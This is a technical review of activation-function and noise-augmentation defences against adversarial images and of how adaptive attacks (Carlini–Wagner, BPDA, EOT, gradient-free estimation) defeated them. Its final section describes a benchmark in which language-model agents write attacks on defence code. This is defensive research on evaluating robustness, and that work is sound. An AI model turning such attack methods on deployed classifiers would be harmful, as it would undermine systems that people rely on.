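The unit at 0.5 passes on the whole change, as it would with ReLU. The unit at 0.95 would rise to 1.05, so the cap limits the increase to 0.05, but a decrease still passes in full. Only a unit whose input is well above the cap blocks changes in both directions. Its gradient is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient works through the other units.

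The cap cannot guarantee any robustness by itself, because a network can learn to stay below it. Dividing the weights and biases of a ReLU network's first layer by 100 makes its outputs 100 times smaller, and multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 restores the original result. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so a large enough factor at each layer brings every value below the cap, and the last layer, which has no cap, can restore the original logits. The resulting BReLU network has the same predictions and adversarial examples as the ReLU network. Training may not produce such a network, so experiments are needed to show whether the cap helps.

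### A bound that ignores the size of the change

Zantedeschi and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that the cap makes a network more stable. They compared it with a bound that Szegedy and colleagues had derived in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a number $M$ that limits how far a change $\Delta x$ can move the output $F$ of a ReLU network:

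$$\|F(x)-F(x+\Delta x)\|\le M\,\|\Delta x\|$$

For a BReLU network they give instead

$$\|F(x)-F(x+\Delta x)\|\le t\,\|\mathbf{1}\|$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector with a 1 for every output. With $n$ outputs its Euclidean length is $\sqrt n$, so for ten outputs and $t=1$ the bound is about 3.16. It follows directly from the cap, since a value that always lies between 0 and $t$ cannot change by more than $t$. They stress that this bound does not depend on the learned weights and is tighter than the first one if $t$ is small enough.

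The first bound is loose. Szegedy and colleagues calculated constants between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of a large network that classified photographs, and the product of those constants is about 790,000. With a product that large, the second bound would be smaller for almost any change to an image.

However, the second bound cannot show whether the predicted class changes. The network's final outputs are softmax probabilities, and two sets of probabilities are at most $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) apart, so every softmax network already satisfies a tighter limit than 3.16, whatever its activation function. The prediction can also change when the output moves by less than 0.03, for example when the probabilities of two classes go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51.

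The argument would still fail if it used logits instead of probabilities, because the bound does not depend on $\Delta x$. The same bound applies to a faint alteration of a handwritten 3 and to a change that replaces the 3 with a real picture of a 7. If it were tight enough to guarantee that the altered 3 keeps its label, it would also guarantee that the picture of the 7 gets that label, and the network would have to give every image the same label.

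A useful guarantee has to take account of both the size of the change and the network's lead for its chosen class. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves that the prediction cannot change if

$$z_{\text{first}}-z_{\text{second}}\ge \sqrt2\,L\,\|\Delta x\|_2$$

where the left side is the gap between the two highest logits and $L$ is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network up to the logits. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), gives the same condition. With a gap of 5 and $L=10$, no change with an L2 length below 0.35 can alter the class. With $L=790{,}000$, the guarantee would cover only changes shorter than about 0.000004. A defender who wants a guarantee of this kind therefore needs a small $L$. Replacing ReLU with BReLU does not lower the layer-by-layer estimate of $L$, because neither function ever stretches a distance and the estimate depends only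 on the weights.

### Noisy copies of the training images

The second half of the defence is Gaussian data augmentation. Zantedeschi and colleagues wanted a network with a low average loss over all the noisy versions of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\Delta x\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)}\;L(\theta,\,x+\Delta x,\,y)$$

Here $L$ is again the training loss, and each pixel in $\Delta x$ receives its own random value with standard deviation $\sigma$. Adversarial training has the same form except that it uses the worst permitted change where this formula uses the average one. Nobody can compute the inner average exactly, so the trainer draws $N$ random samples and uses their mean:

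$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta,\,x+\Delta x_i,\,y)$$

They made ten noisy copies of each image, gave them the original's label and trained on the copies and originals together. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a mid-grey pixel with a value of 0.5 would usually end up between 0.2 and 0.8.

They offered two reasons to prefer noise to adversarial examples. They argued that training on an adversarial example strengthens the network in one direction around an image but leaves it exposed in the others, while noise covers many directions. They also expected Gaussian noise to make the network's confidence fall gradually with distance from the training images, because small deviations are more common than large ones. Plots of the decision boundaries on toy datasets supported this, showing that confidence changed more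 smoothly after training with Gaussian noise than after training with uniform noise or adversarial examples.

The second reason probably does not carry over to real images. Small deviations are the most common for a single pixel, but over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the deviations add up to an L2 length that is almost always close to $0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$. Practically none of the noisy copies therefore lie close to the original, where adversarial examples are found.

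The defence can also add substantial computation to training, despite the claim that it adds almost none. Drawing random numbers takes much less computation than running an attack, and the defender trains only one network. But adding ten noisy copies of every image makes the training set eleven times as large, so training takes about eleven times as long unless the defender makes fewer passes through the data. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps requires a similar amount of computation. Drawing one new noisy version of each image on every pass would require less.

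### FGSM on two architectures

Zantedeschi and colleagues first tested the cap without the noise, on MNIST. They used a plain network with three convolutional layers and a small ResNet, which has a shortcut that carries values past several layers. They attacked each with FGSM, changing every pixel by up to 0.1, and tried the altered images on all four networks. Each row of the table gives one network's accuracy on the images made with each of the four:

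| Network tested | Images from plain, ReLU | Images from plain, BReLU | Images from ResNet, ReLU | Images from ResNet, BReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ReLU | 73.88% | 94.00% | 94.46% | 94.21% |
| Plain, BReLU | 90.16% | 87.74% | 93.65% | 93.91% |
| ResNet, ReLU | 89.49% | 90.73% | 61.88% | 78.70% |
| ResNet, BReLU | 88.26% | 90.02% | 75.94% | 58.51% |

When the attacker used each network's own gradients, the cap raised the plain network's accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74% but lowered the ResNet's from 61.88% to 58.51%. The plain network with BReLU was the best of the four for all changes up to 0.3, which Zantedeschi and colleagues regard as the largest FGSM change that might escape notice.

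They interpreted these results as evidence that errors accumulate through the layers. They wanted to rule out the alternative that attacks succeed by switching off units the network needs. If that were the case, the ResNet's shortcut should have made it more robust and the cap should have done harm. The ResNet was less robust, but the cap did some harm there, so the evidence is mixed. They ran their remaining experiments only on the plain network, where the cap had helped.

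These figures show little sign of gradient masking. The plain BReLU network was more accurate on images made with the plain ReLU network (90.16%) than on images made with its own gradients (87.74%). If its own gradients had been badly misleading, it would probably have been less accurate on the ReLU network's images. However, FGSM takes only one step, so a gain against it could easily disappear under a stronger attack.

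### How far FGSM had to go

Zantedeschi and colleagues measured how much an attacker would have to change an image, which accuracy at a fixed limit does not show. They increased the FGSM change in small steps until the prediction changed, then divided the L2 length of the change by that of the image. They called the average of this ratio robustness. They also measured the average distance from each adversarial image to the nearest training image, and the sensitivity of the loss, which is the average size of its gradient with respect to the pixels. A smaller sensitivity should mean a smoother network.

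| Defence on MNIST | Accuracy | Robustness | Distance to training images | Loss sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.07% | 0.202 | 3.90 | 0.0609 |
| Feature squeezing | 35.61% | 0.143 | 3.01 | 0.1215 |
| Label smoothing | 37.06% | 0.152 | 3.18 | 0.2289 |
| Training on FGSM images | 56.44% | 0.226 | 4.33 | 0.0748 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 73.32% | 0.308 | 6.64 | 0.0741 |
| Noise with ReLU | 73.96% | 0.440 | 10.36 | 0.0244 |
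| Noise with BReLU | 69.56% | 0.471 | 9.31 | 0.0753 |

Feature squeezing reduces every pixel to black or white before classification. Virtual adversarial training penalises a network when a small, deliberately chosen change alters its prediction, regardless of the true label. The paper tested label smoothing in place of defensive distillation.

The full defence more than doubled the change that FGSM needed, from 0.202 to 0.471 on the robustness measure. Most of this gain came from the noise, since training with noise but no cap raised the figure to 0.440. The cap made the result worse on the other three measures. With the cap, the network's loss was also more sensitive than the undefended network's, at 0.0753 against 0.0609. This is hard to reconcile with Zantedeschi and colleagues' conclusion that the overall effect is a smoother and more stable model, although their conclusion fits the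 network trained with noise and ordinary ReLU. Low sensitivity would not prove robustness either, because saturated outputs also have small gradients.

The attack was too weak to support firm conclusions. It was supposed to continue until the prediction changed, yet the undefended network still classified 52.07% of the images correctly, so FGSM apparently failed on about half of them. These failures may also affect the 2017 robustness figures. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a software library that includes the same measure and averages it only over images on which the attack succeeds. If the 2017 figures were averaged this way, 0.202 and 0.471 describe different sets of images, and neither includes the images on which FGSM failed.

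The comparison with adversarial training also used a weak baseline. Zantedeschi and colleagues trained a network, made FGSM images against it and then trained again with those images included. Mądry and colleagues had published their much stronger PGD version a month earlier. The table therefore shows only that noise did better than training with a single set of FGSM images, not how it compares with adversarial training in its standard form.

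### Images made on an undefended network

In a further test, the attacker did not have access to the defended network. Zantedeschi and colleagues made adversarial images on an undefended ResNet with five attacks and gave them to plain networks with different defences. One attack, random FGSM, adds a little random noise to the image before taking the FGSM step. The table shows how accurately three of the networks classified the results:

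| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, noise | MNIST, noise and BReLU | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, noise and BReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.46% | 98.47% | 98.08% | 51.55% | 59.96% | 55.65% |
| Random FGSM | 40.70% | 80.25% | 75.50% | 57.22% | 71.93% | 69.43% |
| DeepFool | 92.95% | 97.84% | 98.00% | 77.76% | 76.80% | 74.97% |
| JSMA | 97.95% | 98.96% | 98.88% | 76.85% | 76.45% | 74.73% |
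| Carlini–Wagner | 93.10% | 97.87% | 98.03% | 77.79% | 76.61% | 74.78% |

On MNIST, both versions of the defence improved accuracy against every attack. The noise nearly doubled accuracy under random FGSM, but feature squeezing did better, at 91.09%.

On CIFAR-10, the defence helped against the two forms of FGSM but slightly reduced robustness to DeepFool, JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Under those three attacks, the undefended network beat the noise-trained one by 0.4 to 1.2 points and the full defence by 2.1 to 3.0 points. Zantedeschi and colleagues write that their methods made the network consistently more robust than the other defences did. This is correct for noise alone, but label smoothing narrowly beat the full defence under the same three attacks.

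The likely reason is that few of these images transferred. DeepFool and the basic Carlini–Wagner attack produce images that only just fool the network under attack, and such images transfer poorly. The accuracies of 75% to 78% may therefore be close to the networks' ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. In that case, the three rows mainly show that noise lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point and the cap lowered it by another two.

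The same problem makes the good MNIST result under the Carlini–Wagner attack unconvincing. An attacker who expected to rely on transfer would raise the attack's confidence parameter, or train a copy of the defended network and attack that. The published tables contain no results for a Carlini–Wagner attack on the defended network itself. In a November 2017 talk, *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, the same three researchers called the Carlini–Wagner attack the "strongest to date", but their table of results for it again covered only transferred images.

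### Carlini and Wagner's white-box test

Carlini and Wagner (2017) published the missing test the same month, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They attacked the defence and two others that clean images before classification. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description, with the same cap and amounts of noise. They ran their L2 attack as they would against an undefended network, on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target.

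The attack succeeded on every image. That alone says little, because the attack has no limit on the size of the change, and a large enough change will fool any network. The average L2 distance is more informative:

| Network | MNIST | Increase | CIFAR-10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | | 0.56 | |
| BReLU | 2.14 | 5% | 0.58 | 4% |
| Noise | 2.66 | 30% | 0.66 | 18% |
| Noise and BReLU | 2.58 | 26% | 0.67 | 20% |

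In the original experiments, the full defence increased the change FGSM needed on MNIST by 133%. Under the stronger attack, the increase was 26%. Carlini and Wagner give this second increase as 30%, but that is the figure for noise alone.

Zantedeschi and colleagues had measured distance with FGSM, which does not search for the smallest change that fools a network, and a rough conversion shows that it greatly overestimated the distance. An MNIST digit has an L2 length of about 9, so a robustness of 0.471 corresponds to a change of a little over 4. Carlini and Wagner needed 2.58 on average, even though reaching a particular wrong class is harder than reaching any wrong class. The two groups trained different networks, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Unlike defensive distillation, the defence did not make the gradients vanish, so Carlini and Wagner's attack worked without modification.

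The gain on CIFAR-10 is also smaller than the differences between undefended classifiers. Carlini and Wagner attacked three undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers in the same paper, one for each defence, and the average distances were 0.30, 0.43 and 0.56. The defence raised the last figure by 0.11. Defensive distillation had increased the distance on CIFAR-10 by 82%, from a lower starting point, and it was not secure either.

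Carlini and Wagner's re-implementation differs from the original in one way that might matter. They drew fresh noise for each training image and trained only on the noisy versions, while Zantedeschi and colleagues kept the original images and added ten noisy copies of each. The original method could have produced somewhat different distances, but probably not a secure network, since both methods train the network to classify the same kind of noisy image. The noise on CIFAR-10 typically has an L2 length of about 2.8, four times that of the average adversarial change. Adversarial changes can be this much shorter because random noise rarely points in the direction that harms the network most.

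### Whether the attacks became visible

Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that the defence's designers never claimed perfect security. The designers claimed only that an attacker would have to change an image so much that the attack, in their talk's words, "becomes visually detectable". They supported this with MNIST digits altered by FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA, on which the changes needed to fool the defended network were much easier to see. FGSM's changes are bound to be conspicuous on MNIST because they can turn the plain black background grey.

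Carlini and Wagner reply that adversarial images for the defended network are no easier to detect than those for an undefended one. The CIFAR-10 results clearly support this. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.67 for the defended network alters each value by about 3.1 of the 255 brightness levels, compared with 2.6 for the undefended network, and people are unlikely to notice the extra half a level.

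The case is less clear on MNIST. A change of 2.58 spread evenly would be about 23 levels per pixel, which a person could probably see against a black background. But the undefended network's 2.04 is already about 19 levels, so most of the visible change would be there without the defence. Both groups relied on sample images to judge what people would notice. Even if the claim holds, it would help only where someone looks at the images before acting on the classifier's output, and many classifiers are used so that nobody has to look.

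Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence try adaptive white-box attacks on it before claiming robustness. In this case, running their existing attack on the defended network, without adapting it, would have been enough to reveal the weakness. The attack had been public for almost a year when the defence appeared, and Zantedeschi and colleagues had already run it on an undefended network to make images for their transfer tests.

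### The cap and the noise compared

In the white-box tests, noise alone accounts for essentially the whole gain. The cap alone increased the distance by 4% or 5%, and adding it to a noise-trained network reduced the distance by 3% on MNIST and increased it by 2% on CIFAR-10. Differences this small could come from random variation between training runs. The original transfer tests support the same conclusion, because adding the cap to the noise lowered accuracy against all five attacks on CIFAR-10 and three of the five on MNIST.

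Earlier experiments on a larger scale had already suggested that a cap would not help much. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Alexey Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a one-step attack that moves each image towards the class the network considers least likely. They compared ReLU with a version capped at 6. The two classified unaltered images about equally well, at 77.5% and 77.7%. The next table gives their accuracy under an iterative version of the attack, with the limit in brightness levels out of 255:

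| Limit | ReLU | ReLU capped at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The cap clearly helped against very small changes, but at the usual limit of 8 both networks failed almost completely. Against the one-step attack used in training, the capped network was slightly worse at every limit. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that changing the activation function could be an additional defence against iterative attacks, and these figures support little more than that.

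The more recent *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) also gives no reason to prefer a cap. It compares eleven activation functions in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, including HardTanh, which limits its output to between −1 and 1. Ordinary ReLU gave the best combination of accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. The attack was FGSM, so the ranking might change under a stronger one.

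Earlier results with noise were less favourable than those from 2017. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on images with random noise instead of adversarial changes. Under FGSM with a limit of 8, the network trained on noise scored 34.4%, compared with 37.9% for a normally trained network. Their noise was much weaker than in the 2017 defence, with a standard deviation of half the attacker's limit, or about 0.03 at the largest limit they tested. Stronger noise may explain why Zantedeschi and colleagues saw an improvement, particularly on MNIST, where a network can still recognise most digits under heavy noise.

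### The noise method in a software library

The noise method remained in use after the defence was defeated. At the November 2017 talk, Zantedeschi and her two co-authors announced that they would soon release their own library of attacks and defences, then called nemesis. All three also contributed to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library described by Nicolae and colleagues. Its defences include Gaussian data augmentation, which is credited to the 2017 paper. Bounded ReLU is not listed and is covered only by a passing reference to defences that modify a classifier's architecture.

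The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox still includes the method, but its default settings differ greatly from those of the original experiments. According to the documentation page for *art.defences.preprocessor*, the library adds one noisy copy of each image, where Zantedeschi and colleagues used ten, and the default standard deviation is 1.0. For pixels between 0 and 1, that is more than three times the noise they used on MNIST and twenty times what they used on CIFAR-10. A user who accepts the defaults will train on copies in which most photographs are barely recognisable. The page has warnings about the limitations of several other defences, including label smoothing and feature squeezing, but none for Gaussian augmentation.

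## JumpReLU, k-winners-take-all and saturating activations

JumpReLU, k-winners-take-all and saturating activations interfere with an attacker's gradients much more than bounded ReLU, which leaves them mostly intact. Saturating networks keep their units in flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero, while JumpReLU and k-winners-take-all make a unit's output discontinuous.

### Units in flat regions

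Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) took the idea for *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* from nerve cells. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that attacks work because a unit adds up many small changes. Nayebi and Ganguli point out that parts of a real neuron act more like switches, usually far below or far above their threshold, so a small change in the input hardly affects them.

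To push artificial units into similar states, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\phi_c(h_i^l)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the input to the activation function of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $\phi_c$ measures how far that input is from the nearest flat region. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and they raised it gradually from zero during training. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so a unit with an input of 3 adds 3 to the inner sum and a unit with an input of −2 adds nothing. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, flattens out as its output approaches 0 or 1. For sigmoid units they used the slope as the penalty, which is 0.25 at $z=0$ but only 0.000045 at $z=10$. An attacker's gradient contains the product of such slopes across layers, so it shrinks very quickly.

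They tested three kinds of network on MNIST, using FGSM with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. The table gives accuracy under attack:

| Network | Ordinary training | Training on FGSM images | Saturating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid units | 0% | 81.71% | 94.43% |
| ReLU units | 0.41% | 91.04% | 94.59% |
| Convolutional, ReLU | 5.62% | 83.83% | 98.45% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by 2.9 points for the plain ReLU network and by less than one point for the others. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported strong resistance to iterative attacks.

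Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied the next month in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images every element was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged. The network's accuracy was 96.6% under attack and 97.2% on unaltered digits.

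Brendel and Bethge avoided zero gradients by computing the gradient on a copy of the network with a lower gain, meaning that each sigmoid's input is multiplied by a number below 1. If a unit's input is 40, its output is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic stores it as 1 and its slope as 0. A gain of 0.25 reduces the input to 10. The output hardly changes, at 0.99995, but the slope is now large enough to store. They found that FGSM worked well at gains below about 0.001, so many units probably lay much further into the flat region than the one in this example.

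They then gave the resulting images to the original saturated network, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. In the ReLU version, the softmax had saturated, as in defensive distillation. Scaling down the last layer's outputs cut accuracy under attack from 98.0% to 8.4%.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not rule out that Nayebi and Ganguli's networks were more robust than their own copies. But the original results are weak evidence of greater robustness, because zero gradients would have stopped the iterative attacks too.

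### A threshold added after training

Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, proposed a defence that a designer can add to a finished network. The function is

$$J(z)=\begin{cases}0, & z\le\kappa\\ z, & z>\kappa\end{cases}$$

With $\kappa=0$ this is ordinary ReLU. A higher $\kappa$ removes small positive signals, in the hope that many of them come from the attacker. The next table shows the effect on a single unit when $\kappa=0.4$, the value they used for a small CIFAR-10 network:

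| Input before the attack | Input after | Change in ReLU output | Change in JumpReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 0.41 | +0.02 | +0.41 |
| 1.00 | 1.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The threshold completely blocks the push from 0.10 to 0.30. But a push of 0.02 that crosses the threshold raises the output by 0.41, about twenty times as much as it would with ReLU. JumpReLU therefore helps only if it blocks more harmful changes than it magnifies, and an attacker can look for units close to the threshold.

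JumpReLU suits a network trained with ReLU because the two functions differ only for inputs between 0 and $\kappa$. Larger inputs pass through unchanged, so the weights the network already learned still work. The designer tries several values of $\kappa$ on held-out images and chooses one with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In Erichson and colleagues' experiments, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points on MNIST and between about 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

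They tested JumpReLU with PGD, DeepFool and a trust region attack, which they used as a faster substitute for the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool and the trust region attack fooled the networks on nearly every image, so the table gives the average size of the change they needed, as a percentage of the image's own size. Each cell shows the result with ReLU and then with JumpReLU:

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Change needed, DeepFool (L2) | Change needed, trust region |
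|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 99.55%, 99.53% | 66.69%, 83.21% | 21.8%, 44.9% | 18.9%, 25.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.31%, 92.58% | 0.37%, 0.95% | 1.8%, 18.5% | 1.3%, 1.9% |
| WideResNet trained partly on FGSM images, CIFAR-10 | 93.72%, 93.01% | 60.43%, 67.89% | 7.5%, 43.8% | 4.8%, 6.1% |

On the ordinary WideResNet, DeepFool needed changes ten times as large as before, while the trust region attack needed changes less than 1.5 times as large. The trust region figure is the better guide because it shows that adversarial images exist much closer to the originals than DeepFool's results suggest. DeepFool uses the gradient to estimate where the nearest boundary lies, and the gradient contains no information about a jump further along. Its larger figures probably reflect this difficulty more than any real increase in distance.

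The PGD results may also overstate the network's robustness. On CIFAR-10 the attack took only seven steps, on the assumption that the attacker has limited computing power. Erichson and colleagues found that more steps fooled the network on more images. A network with 93.01% accuracy on unaltered images and 67.89% under a strong attack at 8/255 would not be far behind the current RobustBench leader, and partial training on FGSM images is unlikely to have produced such a network.

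In another test, the attacker made adversarial images on the ReLU network and the defender classified them with JumpReLU. The results looked better for the small CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy under PGD rose from 6.38% to 45.75%, but the ordinary WideResNet still scored only 0.39%.

### Three causes of masked gradients

By 2018 so many defences had this kind of weakness that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, classified the causes. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design, and distinguish three types:

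- **Shattered gradients** do not exist or are wrong, either because the network contains an operation with no useful derivative or because the arithmetic breaks down. JumpReLU's threshold is an example of the former, and the rounding in a saturating network is an example of the latter.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from one calculation to the next because the defence makes random choices while classifying. Erichson and colleagues also tried a JumpReLU that draws a new $\kappa$ each time the network runs.
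- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** arise when a defence strings together a very long computation, such as a loop that repeatedly adjusts the image before classifying it. Multiplying so many derivatives gives a result that is far too large or far too small.

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real network but, when calculating the gradient, replaces the troublesome function with a smooth one that resembles it. A suitable replacement for JumpReLU would be

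$$\tilde J(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-2\beta(z-\kappa)}}$$

which rises steeply near $\kappa$ when $\beta$ is large. For the unit with an input of 0.39, the derivative of JumpReLU is zero, so the gradient wrongly implies that a small push would have no effect. With $\beta=50$, the derivative of the smooth version is about 7.9. The attacker now knows that this unit is sensitive and which way to push it.

BPDA is more effective because the real network still processes the image. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. In Erichson and colleagues' transfer test, the attacker similarly used ReLU for both passes, so the results don't show how JumpReLU would fare against BPDA.

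For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages over the defence's random choices. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are independent random draws and $L_{r_i}$ is the loss with draw $r_i$, the attacker follows

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

When gradients explode or vanish, the attacker can write the image as a differentiable function $x=h(z)$ and search over $z$ instead. If the attacker chooses $h$ so that the defence's loop leaves the images it produces unchanged, the gradient need not pass through the loop.

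Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

They also warned that something is probably wrong if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient-based attacks miss. The success rate should also rise as larger changes are allowed, and reach 100% when there is no limit. The randomised JumpReLU shows the last of these warning signs. On the WideResNet trained partly on FGSM images, the trust region attack succeeded only 70.73% of the time, although its changes averaged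 18.1% of the image's size. Erichson and colleagues acknowledge that obfuscated gradients do not guarantee safety, but report no attack that averages over the random thresholds.

No one seems to have published an adaptive attack on either version of JumpReLU. The fixed version probably offers little protection to an ordinary network, given how well the trust region attack worked without adaptation. How much protection it adds to a properly adversarially trained network is still unknown.

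### Competing for a place in the output

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) designed an activation function to resist these attacks. Their k-winners-take-all function (k-WTA) keeps the $k$ largest values across a whole layer and sets the others to zero. They set $k$ as a fixed share of the layer, usually 10% or 20%.

Suppose a layer has four units and $k=2$. An attack lowers the second unit's value by 0.01 and raises the third's by the same amount:

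| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values before the attack | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| k-WTA output before | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Values after the attack | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| k-WTA output after | 0.90 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

The third unit replaces the second as a winner. If a unit in the next layer gives these four outputs weights of 1, 2, −2 and 0.5, its total falls from 1.92 to −0.12. With ReLU it would fall only from 0.97 to 0.93. The gradient before the attack is calculated with the original winners fixed, so it gives a predicted fall of 0.02, but the actual fall is 2.04.

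Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a layer with random weights, the change to the image needed to alter the set of winners gets smaller as the layer gets wider. In a deep network, a change of winners in an early layer can cause further changes in later ones. They argue that training still works because a change in the weights alters the winners for only a few training images at a time, so the average loss barely jumps.

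They also argued that BPDA would fail, because they knew of no smooth function that could approximate k-WTA and expected the errors of any approximation to build up from layer to layer.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-18 with a limit of 0.031, and k-WTA kept 10% of each layer. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of four white-box attacks and one transfer attack:

| Training | Activation | Unaltered images | Lowest accuracy under attack |
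|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% |

k-WTA appeared to raise accuracy on adversarial images by 13.1 points for an ordinary network and 7.1 for an adversarially trained one, while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by about four points. Xiao and colleagues also checked for one of the 2018 warning signs by making adversarial images on an independently trained copy of each network. They found that these images did less damage than white-box attacks.

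### Looking past the jumps

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues explain why that check gave false reassurance. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights can represent images very differently, so adversarial images made to fool one often fail to fool the other. A weak transfer attack can therefore succeed less often than a white-box attack that is itself failing. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) likewise criticises the transfer test as weak and not adaptive.

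Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, whereas Xiao and colleagues had used at most 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by chance. They then plotted how the network's preference for the correct class changed as they altered an image slightly in a random direction. Even with changes below 0.1%, the plot consisted of level stretches separated by sudden jumps. A gradient describes only the stretch on which it was calculated, and these stretches are far too short for it to guide a change of 8/255.

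The remedy was to measure the loss over a wider area. One way to do this without gradients is to add random noise $\delta_j$ to the image, subtract the same noise from another copy, and compare the two losses:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\delta_j\big(L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big)$$

Each pair shows whether the loss is higher in the direction of $\delta_j$ or in the opposite direction, and averaging $N$ pairs gives an overall slope. In the four-unit example, the local gradient along the attacker's direction is −2. A shift of 0.02 in that direction gives the next unit a total of −0.14, and a shift of 0.02 the other way gives it a total of 1.96. The slope between these two points is −52.5, which reflects the jump.

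Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random perturbations per step, in such pairs, with a standard deviation of 8/255. They set out to test an attack that compares losses, but the formula they print averages gradients at the perturbed images. Either version is slow, because 100 steps require two million runs of the network per image. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained k-WTA network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

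The adversarial training result shows that k-WTA reduced robustness, since an adversarially trained ReLU network keeps over 40% accuracy under strong attacks. PGD rarely found adversarial images on the k-WTA network, so training against PGD gave little protection. Tramèr and colleagues did not need to settle whether a smooth approximation to k-WTA exists, and they leave the question open.

k-WTA was one of thirteen recent defences in their study, and they greatly reduced the accuracy or detection rates claimed for all of them. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks of some kind, often ones designed for earlier defences. The new attacks were generally simpler and used only known techniques. One defence passed its logits through $\log(\exp(y))$, which has no effect on paper but makes gradients numerically unstable, and removing that step was enough to defeat it. Because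 no single attack worked on all thirteen, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AI agents as attackers

Several of the same researchers later tested how far language models could automate such attacks. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within the usual limits. The attack succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy by more than half.

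k-WTA was among the easier targets. An agent based on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%, and agents based on three other models reduced it to 10% or less. Tramèr and colleagues had published a successful attack and its code years before, so the models might have seen it in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much overall, because giving an agent the earlier attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

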